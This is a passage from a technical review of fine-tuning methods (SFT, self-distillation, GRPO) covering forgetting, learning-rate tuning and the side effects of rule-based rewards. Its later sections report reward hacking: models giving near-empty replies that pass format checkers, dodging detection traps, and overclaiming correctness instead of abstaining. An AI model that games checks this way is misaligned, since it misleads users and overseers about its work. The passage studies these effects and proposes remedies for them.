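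The researchers tested 19 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, eight for mathematics, eight for programming and three for estimating the nutritional content of meals. SFT on its own lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 points across 11 measures. Much of this loss comes from two measures of the nutrition models. The share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, and the share that recognised when a query wasn't about food fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. Without those two measures, the average loss is about 24 points. That is still large, but most of these were published models whose developers had no particular reason to tune them to keep their general abilities.

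Using both models together kept general scores within 2.2 points of the base model's on average and preserved most of the benefit of fine-tuning. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base models averaged 11.3%, the fine-tuned models 56.0% and the combination 53.8%. The combination also handled problems that needed both sets of abilities. It solved 64.0% of mathematics questions that came with conditions on the reply and scored 45.8% for meeting those conditions, compared with 65.0% and 21.3% for SFT alone.

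These results suggest that a prompt can convey much of what SFT teaches. SDFT also relies on this, but it trains the result back into one set of weights, while this method requires the developer to run two models for every query.

### When no sampled answer is correct

Unlike SFT, RLVR can't improve a model that never solves any of the training problems, however long it trains, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when all the answers in a group are equally wrong.

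Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on facts that were new to it, about natural disasters that took place after its training data ended. It answered none of the questions correctly, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given it nothing to learn from. SFT on questions and answers raised accuracy to 80%, and SDFT, with the article and the answer in the teacher's prompt, raised it to 89%.

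The usual solution is to run SFT before reinforcement learning, but the SFT stage can do the damage that reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *S-GRPO* (Supervised GRPO), instead sample five answers per question and use a reference answer only if all five fail. If at least one passes, training continues as in GRPO. Otherwise, the trainer replaces the least probable answer with the reference answer, which receives a reward of 1. The group's mean reward is then 0.2 and its standard deviation 0.4, so the reference answer gets an advantage of 2 and each remaining failed answer gets −0.5.

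They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table shows results after training on image captions. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches ones written by people.

| Method | CIDEr | IFEval (%) | MMMU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.23 | 62.1 | 51.2 |
| SFT | 1.02 | 20.7 | 42.4 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 0.77 | 53.2 | 49.7 |
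| GRPO | 0.27 | 65.1 | 52.2 |
| SFT, then a GRPO variant | 0.99 | 30.1 | 45.2 |
| S-GRPO, reference answer in every group | 1.02 | 60.7 | 50.1 |
| S-GRPO | 1.01 | 65.0 | 52.1 |

GRPO kept the old abilities but barely learned the new caption style. It learned almost nothing on chest X-ray reports. S-GRPO came close to SFT on both tasks without lowering IFEval or MMMU scores.

The result for the version with a reference answer in every group is harder to explain. This version imitates outside text throughout training, yet it lost only 1.4 points on IFEval, while SFT lost 41. GRPO's limits on each update, the competing sampled answers or different training settings could be responsible. Training on outside answers therefore did not always cause heavy forgetting in this experiment. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) were not an adequate substitute here because, although they lowered IFEval only to 54.2%,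 their captions scored 0.12, worse than the base model's.

For each problem, Gan and colleagues' method, GFT, groups one expert solution with three from a larger model and four from the model being trained, then compares their rewards as GRPO does. It also reduces the gradient for tokens whose probability is below a threshold, so that an unfamiliar expert token can't dominate an update.

### What the methods cost

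| Method | Answers generated during training | Main extra cost compared with SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighted SFT | None | Very little |
| SFT with replay | None, if the replay text is ready beforehand | Extra text in each step |
| SDFT | One per prompt | About 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time |
| GRPO | A group per prompt, from four to 64 in the studies discussed here | Generating and training on the whole group |
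| SDPO | A group per prompt | As GRPO, plus a teacher pass over each answer |
| SFT-as-context | None | Two models run for every query |

The computation GRPO needs grows roughly in proportion to group size. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about four more, so SFT needs about six operations per parameter for each token of the example. GRPO also has to generate each token it trains on, which brings its total to about eight. A group of eight answers therefore takes almost 11 times as much computation as SFT on one answer of the same length, and a group of 64 takes about 85 times as much. The difference in time can be larger still, because a model has to generate its tokens one after another. Iterative-SFT avoids some of that delay by sampling new answers only once per epoch.

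The total compute needed to learn a skill depends on more than the compute used per prompt. Hübotter and colleagues found that, with Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, SDPO took 50 minutes to match five hours of GRPO. SFT can also need many trial runs to find settings that don't damage the model. Those trials may be worthwhile, since Joshi and colleagues report that ordinary SFT is competitive with SDFT once they choose its learning rate and batch size for retaining existing abilities as well as learning the new task.

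## Does the gap remain when supervised fine-tuning is tuned for retention?

Fine-tuning requires a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and a batch size, the number of examples averaged into one update. Developers usually try several combinations and keep the one that scores best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is a bad way to measure how much SFT makes a model forget. Several combinations may score almost the same on the new task, and a developer who looks only at that score can pick one that gains a point but badly damages the model's other abilities. The result of a comparison with reinforcement learning then depends on the choice of settings as well as the training method.

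One of their examples is the tool-use run in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more than ten points across six general tests. The table compares it with a gentler run on the same data. Scores are percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Training | Learning rate and batch size | Tool use | Six-test mean | IFEval | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | – | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 |
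| SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 |
| SFT | 10⁻⁵, 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 |
| SDFT | 10⁻⁵, 64 | 67.35 | 64.39 | 69.11 | 65.44 |

The gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test. It kept 9.27 points more of the model's general ability.

The gentler run used batches a quarter of the size, so it made four times as many updates. Each update was about a fifth as large, so the weights could still have moved about 80% as far in total.

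### SFT against SDFT when both are tuned

The main experiment compares SFT with SDFT, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a worked example. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. They measured retention of nine abilities, using the six general tests (with a second programming test added to HumanEval), MATH and the two safety tests.

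They tried 21 combinations for SFT, from seven learning rates and three batch sizes. They tried 42 for SDFT because they also varied how quickly the teacher follows the student. For each method, they kept the combination whose gain minus drop was largest on a set of validation questions, then reported scores on different questions, except for tool use, where 97 questions were too few to split. They also looked for the largest gain when the drop was limited to two or three points.

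| Task | Method | Gain | Drop | Best gain, drop limited to 2 | Best gain, drop limited to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

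SDFT and SFT perform about equally on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the model learned more and forgot less with SDFT, and when forgetting was limited to three points, it gained more than twice as much as with SFT. Much of the difference in forgetting is in mathematics. The base model scored 72.3% on MATH, and after bar-exam training it scored 52.9% with SFT and 70.0% with SDFT. Instruction following fell by about 23 points with both methods. Many of the bar-exam test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gains on that task partly reflect recall.

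With the 14-billion-parameter version of the model, SFT gained 26.5 points on chemistry with a drop of 1.3, while SDFT gained 29.8 with a drop of 3.1. On the bar exam, SDFT had both a larger gain than SFT (24.6 against 19.9) and a smaller drop (3.0 against 5.3).

If SFT settings had been chosen by new-task score alone, the choice for chemistry would have gained 2.2 points more on the new task than the joint rule's choice, but lost 7.1 points more in general abilities. For tool use and the bar exam, both rules would have picked the same setting. The best tool-use score in the search came from a fairly gentle combination of a 2 × 10⁻⁵ learning rate and a batch size of 16. A developer who searched widely enough would therefore have avoided the worst tool-use runs without measuring retention, and part of the problem in earlier comparisons may be that they included too few settings.

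SDFT also needs to be tuned with retention in mind. On the bar exam, choosing settings by score alone would have added 0.1 points to the gain and 3.1 points to the drop. SDFT's advantage is that it tolerates a wider range of learning rates before the losses become severe, and its losses are smaller, especially on tool use and the bar exam.

The same adjustment worked when SFT learned two tasks in a row. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the tool-use stage, the model forgot much of the chemistry it had learned first. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ and smaller batches, it kept the chemistry and its general abilities about as well as SDFT did. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing forgetting as severe as the original SDFT study reported for SFT, even when they chose settings only for performance on the new task, and they don't know why.

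### The reruns with GRPO

SDFT is on-policy, but it isn't RLVR. Joshi and colleagues tested RLVR only in a smaller experiment, where they reran four comparisons from Chen and colleagues using the data and evaluation code released with that study. One was the original study's worst case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on MMLU. The table gives gains and drops in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

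| Model and trained task | SFT as in the original, gain | Drop | Gentler SFT, gain | Drop | GRPO, gain | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

With the original settings, SFT dropped 21 to 32 points more than GRPO. Changing only the learning rate and batch size reduced the difference to between 1.8 points in SFT's favour and 3.6 points in GRPO's. Most of the gap in these four cases therefore came from the settings.

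Some of the gap remains. If the four cases are scored by gain minus drop, the rule Joshi and colleagues use for SDFT, GRPO is ahead in three: by 2.9 points on IFEval with the larger model, 5.1 on MMLU with the smaller one, and a negligible 0.6 on IFEval with the smaller one. SFT is ahead by about two points on MMLU with the larger model, where GRPO's gain varied considerably between seeds (a standard deviation of 3.9 points). GRPO also ran with a single recipe, while SFT benefited from a search.

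The reruns leave out Countdown because the released SFT examples for that puzzle contain no reasoning. In the original study, GRPO had its largest lead on Countdown. The missing reasoning might explain some of that lead, but nobody has run the comparison with examples that include it.

It is also unclear which learning rate the original study used for SFT. The appendix by Chen and colleagues gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, but Joshi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate in the released training script. Their results suggest that the original study used the script's rate. SFT on IFEval caused a drop of 25.9 points at the higher rate, close to the 27.8 in the original study, and a drop of 1.6 at the lower rate. The lower-rate run also used smaller batches, but those mean more updates and shouldn't have made the drop smaller. If the original study ran SFT at 5 × 10⁻⁵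 and GRPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, as in the rerun, then SFT had ten times GRPO's learning rate in a comparison that looked evenly matched.

### Why smaller steps forget less

Joshi and colleagues don't try to explain the effect, and they were not the first to see it. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 patient notes from which the model has to calculate a clinical score. General ability here is the average score on IFEval, HumanEval and a test of grade-school mathematics. All figures are percentages.

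| Model | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

The lower learning rate reduced the medical score by 2.4 points but kept the general average 31 points higher. It also preserved more general ability than TALR, a change to the loss that Lin and colleagues propose. Much like DFT, TALR gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. At the higher rate, TALR raised the general average from 38.1% to 50.2%, still far below plain SFT's average at the lower rate. They report, though, that general ability still fell in some experiments at the low rate, and that in others the low rate left a noticeable gap on the new task.

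Their theory treats a language model as a compressor and measures forgetting as the number of extra bits that the fine-tuned model needs to encode general text. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, they bound this by

extra bits ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ is the effective size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first, so the theorem allows for some loss however gentle the training is. It is an upper limit and does not say how much a particular run will forget.

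A second result is that the largest step that keeps forgetting within a chosen tolerance is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of improbable tokens in a typical example. Examples with a quarter as many such tokens therefore allow steps twice as large. This fits an experiment in classifying shopping results, where models trained on bare labels tolerated a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ better than models trained on labels with reasoning. It fits less well with the jigsaw experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which training on bare answers did the most damage, so forgetting must depend on more than the number of improbable tokens.

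Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on conversations at a range of learning rates and compared the models at points where they had the same training loss. Those trained at higher rates scored lower on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. The models had fitted the new data equally well, so the lower scores can't be explained by having learned more of it.

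To see how far the internal representations had moved, they took the k directions in which a layer's activations vary most, before and after training, and averaged the angles between the two sets:

mean principal angle = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_newᵀ).

The rows of Q_base and Q_new are those directions, and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. The angle is zero if the two sets span the same space. At any given training loss, the angle was larger for models trained at higher learning rates.

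This happens because large steps turn the representations more for the same reduction in loss. Within a single update, the angle they turn through grows roughly in proportion to the step size, but the loss falls less than proportionally. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 3 units and turns the representations by 1, while a step of size 2 lowers the loss by 4 units and turns them by 2. Lowering the loss by 12 units would take four small steps, with a total turn of 4, or three large steps, with a total turn of 6.

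This helps explain the reruns. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gentler setting made eight times as many updates as the run that lost 33 points on MMLU, at a fifth of the learning rate. Its steps added up to 1.6 times the length of that run's, yet it lost nothing on MMLU. The explanation also fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't.

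How much a model forgets also depends on the base model. Rofin and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions change when they add slight random noise to its weights, a property they call sharpness. Later pretraining checkpoints were sharper and forgot more at the same fine-tuning learning rate. For one 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, sharpness and forgetting both jumped when its developers began lowering the learning rate near the end of pretraining. It is uncertain whether lowering the rate caused the jumps, because sharpness was about the same when Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining for 2,000 steps with and without lowering it.

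There is probably no learning rate that is safe in general. Lin and colleagues found a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ very damaging, while Joshi and colleagues, using other models and data, found that twice that rate did little damage. Rofin and colleagues also compared models by how well they fitted the training examples, not by how well they did the new task on fresh questions, so a developer can't tell from their results how much less of the new skill a model learns at a low rate.

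### How the original studies stand up

Not every study chose its settings by performance on the new task alone. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the frontiers between new-task performance and retention, including both gentle and aggressive training runs, and RLVR still did better.

However, Shenfeld and colleagues' frontier includes only the settings they tried, and their SFT learning rates started at 10⁻⁵ for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Lin and colleagues trained a model of the same family and size, which lost much of its general ability at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and kept far more of it at 10⁻⁶. On the other hand, Joshi and colleagues found a very good SFT setting for chemistry at 3 × 10⁻⁵, well inside the range that Shenfeld and colleagues covered, though with a larger model. It is unclear which result is the better guide to the 3-billion-parameter experiments. Nobody in this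 exchange has rerun the mathematics comparison, where SFT's losses were steepest.

When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate for Self-SFT from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ and trained for up to ten epochs, the model forgot less but fell short of the target score. They didn't run the same test on SFT with a larger model's answers.

The shortfall may come from too few updates. If the batch size was the usual one, ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate give a total step length half that of the ordinary run. In the reruns, the gentler setting that worked for the 1-billion-parameter model used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16 instead of 128, for a total 1.6 times that of the ordinary run. Lowering the learning rate without also shrinking the batches can leave a model undertrained, which is easy to mistake for a limit of SFT.

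Even so, Chen and colleagues were partly right, because tuning makes the trade-off between learning and forgetting much milder but does not remove it for some tasks. On IFEval, gentler SFT reduced the gain by 4.4 points for the larger Llama model and 1.6 points for the smaller one. In the chemistry experiments, a third epoch at a low learning rate helped slightly but did not reach the best scores from higher rates.

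The results of Lai and colleagues are more open to the objection that SFT was not tuned for retention. Their learning rate for SFT was ten times that for RLVR, and SFT had batches of 24 examples while RLVR sampled answers to 512 prompts at a time. SFT therefore took larger steps, and probably many more of them in each pass through the data. SFT may well damage general abilities with these settings, but the results are weak evidence of how it would do at a learning rate chosen to protect them.

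### Lost abilities and missed answers

Better tuning doesn't help if the test mismeasures what the model retains. Joshi and colleagues split their retention tests into those where the model writes a response and those where the scorer compares the model's probabilities for fixed options. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on the written-response tests and by 3 to 8 points on the fixed-option tests. The ability to write a usable answer may be more fragile than the knowledge it requires. But some of the drop could also be a failure to bring out knowledge that the model still has, and Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both ways to find out.

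Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek-language experiments show how easily a change in the way a model formats its answers can be mistaken for a change in ability. They asked for every answer on a final line in a set format. The scorer read that line or, if it was missing, searched the rest of the reply, and it recorded how often it had to search. In the three runs that differed only in random seed, the line was missing from 10%, 41% and 3% of replies. The run with 41% also had the unusually low overall score.

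The same run did badly on logic questions, where the model has to label a statement true, false or unknown. One change of seed cut the share of true statements labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, with no change on the other two labels. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the model had started to answer "unknown" more readily and that its reasoning was no worse, although the result would look like forgetting from the average score alone.

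These habits can bias a comparison between the two methods because RLVR tends to correct them. After SFT, about 24% of the Greek model's answers skipped the requested format. RLVR cut this to 2.5%, and a control run with random rewards had no such effect. The change helps users who need that format, but a higher score after RLVR may partly reflect that the scorer can now find the answers. An SFT model that skips the format may have just as much knowledge.

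Tests that compare fixed options have the opposite weakness. Judging by the 7-billion-parameter results, they make forgetting hardest to detect. On these tests, the Greek models stayed within a few points of their base models after SFT. It is encouraging that they seem to have forgotten so little, since they are large for this literature, with 21 to 36 billion total parameters. However, they were trained with low-rank adapters and some English replay.

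### What a fair comparison would need

Researchers should choose the settings for both methods by the same rule, on questions kept apart from the final test, with a similar amount of searching. The rule involves a judgment about how to weigh gains against losses. Gain minus drop treats one point on the new task as worth one point on the average of nine abilities, so a 23-point loss in instruction following lowers a model's score by only about 2.5 points. A company whose product depends on instruction following would want a different weighting. Reporting the whole frontier, or the best gain at several limits on the drop, lets readers apply their own weighting.

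If the lowest learning rate tried is the best one, the search should also extend to lower rates, with small batches so that the model still gets enough updates. Researchers can guard against comparing their method with a badly tuned rival by tuning the rival more than their own. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this in each comparison by training SDFT at five or six learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, but running its own method, GCD, only once.

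Measuring nine abilities for every setting takes a lot of compute, but Joshi and colleagues found that most of them rise and fall together. Testing only MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest led to the same choice of settings as the full set on all three tasks. They also tried a shortcut for SFT that starts with the smallest batches, lowers the learning rate whenever the drop in general abilities exceeds two points, and raises it otherwise. The shortcut required testing four settings instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but its choice for the bar exam was 2.7 points worse than the best.

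How many seeds are enough depends on the noise. To detect a true difference D between two methods nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, each needs about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / D]²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. For the Greek benchmark, with σ at 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos work out that a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method and one of 3.2 points takes 40. For the steadier six-test mean in the tool-use runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, three runs are enough to detect a difference of two points.

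The obvious next experiment for RLVR is to repeat the frontier comparison on mathematics with lower SFT learning rates and smaller batches, and to search RLVR's settings just as widely. Researchers could also score the old abilities from both written answers and fixed options, and count the replies that the scorer couldn't read. This would help distinguish lost knowledge from formatting failures.

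## Which abilities does training with rule-based rewards harm?

In the comparisons so far, RLVR left most benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model gets the right answer, so a model can score well even if it no longer answers "I don't know" when it should, or has learned to write replies that pass an automatic check but don't help the reader. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call such side effects the "RLVR tax". They list overconfidence, weaker instruction following and greater exposure to attacks, and acknowledge that SFT on long reasoning causes similar problems. RLVR can also narrow the range of answers a model gives, and a later round can damage what the model learned in an earlier one.

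A rule can change behaviour that it never checks. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how a trait spreads when it goes along with reproductive success. In the simplest case, training multiplies each answer's probability by its reward and rescales, which gives

change in a trait's frequency = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward.

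Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and ignores the user's length limit in 75% of the correct attempts but only 25% of the wrong ones. If the program checks only the final number, the covariance between reward and ignoring the limit is 0.12, so the share of replies that ignore the limit rises by 0.12/0.4 = 0.30, from 45% to 75%. GRPO takes much smaller steps, but Soubki and colleagues found that the equation's estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO. SFT also spreads unwanted traits, but they come from the examples, which a developer can inspect before training.

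### Instructions lost in long reasoning

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote a test of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three conditions on the reply, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model without instruction tuning, on a collection of about 40,000 other mathematics problems. For SFT, they used 18,000 correct solutions generated by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table shows the share of replies that met every condition and the average score on mathematics benchmarks, both in percent.

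| Training | All conditions met | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| GRPO with a format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

GRPO did less damage than SFT and improved mathematics more, but it still reduced the model's limited ability to meet the conditions by about a third. A small extra reward for separating the reasoning from the answer prevented most of that loss but lowered the mathematics score by 3.6 points. With three other Qwen models, both methods lowered compliance by about two points or less, which is hard to distinguish from chance on 420 problems.

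Long reasoning seems to be part of the reason this training harms instruction following. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by reinforcement learning with different length limits, giving no reward to replies that ran over. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the share of replies that met every condition rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, but the mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the share fell from 17.1% to 14.3%, and the mathematics score rose from 36.1% to 39.8%.

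In another test, they repeated the conditions at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it wrote its answer. This raised how often Qwen3-32B met all the conditions from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%. Repeating the conditions therefore restored some of the missing compliance without retraining. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) similarly reports, from tests of 15 models, that explicit reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions.

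Zhang and colleagues found no loss on IFEval after GRPO on competition mathematics, possibly because IFEval prompts rarely need long calculations. A model that loses track of instructions only during long reasoning would still do well on them. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the Trade-off* that a further round of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the reasoning model's own internal signals, improves instruction following while maintaining reasoning.

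### Replies that satisfy only the checker

Tu and colleagues suggest including instruction following in the reward as one remedy. But if a program can check only the conditions on a reply, this can produce replies that meet the conditions and say very little. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model, in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Its answer to one question scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the same question required exactly five numbers in the reply, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

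They then used GRPO to train models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five configurations, on about 95,000 requests with checkable conditions. They tested the models on IFBench, whose conditions are more varied than IFEval's, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each reply answered the request.

| Training | Conditions met (%) | Quality (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| GRPO, rewarding only the conditions | 44.9 | 2.96 |
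| GRPO with CALIF | 34.6 | 4.59 |

Answer quality fell in all five configurations when the model was rewarded only for meeting the conditions. The OLMo 3 models, a published family trained on instruction following alongside other tasks, show the same pattern. In each of three pairs, the model met more conditions after RLVR than before but gave worse answers.

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request x, conditions c and a reply y,

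log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term is the same for every reply. The checking program stands in for the first term on the right, but the reward omits the second term, which measures how plausible the reply is as an answer to the request itself.

Their remedy, CALIF, adds a limited version of the missing term. Before training, the base model writes one reply to the request with the conditions and one without them. The two replies' average log-probabilities per token, given the request alone, set a lower and an upper limit. During training, a reply between the limits earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one condition, and a reply above the upper limit earns nothing. The upper limit is needed because rewarding probability directly led models to repeat predictable phrases.

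Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.8. A bare row of digits at −3 that passes the check gets 1, a real answer at −1.1 that passes gets 1.1, and a repeated phrase at −0.2 gets 0. The 0.1 bonus has a larger effect than its size suggests because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every reply in a group passes, the bonus alone determines which replies training reinforces.

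CALIF increased the number of conditions met by less than half as much as ordinary GRPO did, but its improvements came with a smaller loss of quality. On requests where the base model had failed the check and the trained model passed, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with ordinary GRPO. On three other benchmarks, which score replies against detailed rubrics, CALIF improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, and ordinary GRPO did so in 14.

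Another approach is to have a second model judge the content. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog title in double angle brackets. A model can satisfy the formatting rule by returning the word "title" in brackets. The researchers added a judge that checks whether a reply does what the user wanted. They also wrote trap requests that invite such shortcuts, and kept them out of training so that the model couldn't learn to avoid detection. Adding the judge reduced how often the model took the shortcut on these requests, from 14.5% to 7.6%. With the full method, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 79.5% to 87.4%, and its average on 12 general tests stayed at 75.3%.

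*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also combined programs with a judge. Programs checked conditions such as length, and the language model QwQ-32B judged conditions such as style. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way raised its IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5% and barely changed its MMLU-Pro score, which went from 36.4% to 36.0%. RLVR can therefore teach instruction following without damaging other abilities, but in these studies the reward had to include more than the programmatic check.

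### Saying "I don't know"

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p if it answers and 0 if it says "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". In GRPO, "I don't know" gets the same advantage as a confident mistake.

Penalising wrong answers can make abstaining a better choice than guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p > c/(1 + c). The model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right when the penalty is 1, or more than 25% likely when the penalty is one third.

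Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how the ordinary reward affects how often models decline questions that have no answer, such as word problems with a crucial number missing. They used PPO to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, nine of the twelve refusal rates after training were 2% or lower.

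As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The table gives results in percent for the two instruction-tuned models.

| Test | Qwen 7B, ordinary RLVR | Qwen 7B, with remedy | Llama 8B, ordinary RLVR | Llama 8B, with remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable word problems, refused | 8 | 85 | 0 | 79 |
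| Unanswerable factual questions, refused | 9 | 99 | 1 | 70 |
| MATH-500, correct | 72 | 72 | 43 | 40 |
| AMC 2023 competition, correct | 57 | 50 | 15 | 12 |

The remedy greatly increased refusals but modestly reduced accuracy. It worked less well with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still refused only 4% of the word problems and needed a larger share of unanswerable examples to learn to refuse.

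Shi and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The only answerable questions were mathematical. Because every factual question was unanswerable, a model that had learned to refuse all factual questions would score 100% on the factual test.

The reward also gives the model little reason to learn which questions are beyond its knowledge. Let q be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and p the probability that the model answers correctly if it is answerable. Answering earns an average reward of (1 − q)p, and abstaining earns q. When a question is clearly answerable, q is zero, so guessing is the best policy however small p is. The remedy teaches the model to spot unanswerable questions, which is useful, but it doesn't discourage guessing on answerable questions that are too hard.

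SFT can suppress abstention just as strongly. Tu and colleagues compared published models on factual questions and counted the replies from which they could not extract an answer. They measured accuracy only on the questions that every model in a group attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

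| Model | No answer (count) | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| SFT on reasoning, 14B | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| Reinforcement learning, 14B | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| SFT on reasoning, 32B | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32B | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
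| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

Abstentions fell by almost the same amount in the SFT and reinforcement learning models. Some of that change may be due to format, since replies with no extractable answer also counted as abstentions. The reinforcement learning models were slightly better calibrated than the SFT models at both sizes, and DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. These results are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning generally makes models overconfident. However, the comparison uses finished models instead of matched training runs, and DeepSeek-R1's training also included SFT.

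A pass-or-fail reward ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't correct a model that becomes overconfident. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports that models in controlled environments learned to overclaim that their answers were correct. One possible fix is to subtract from the reward the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a given answer, the expected reward is then highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

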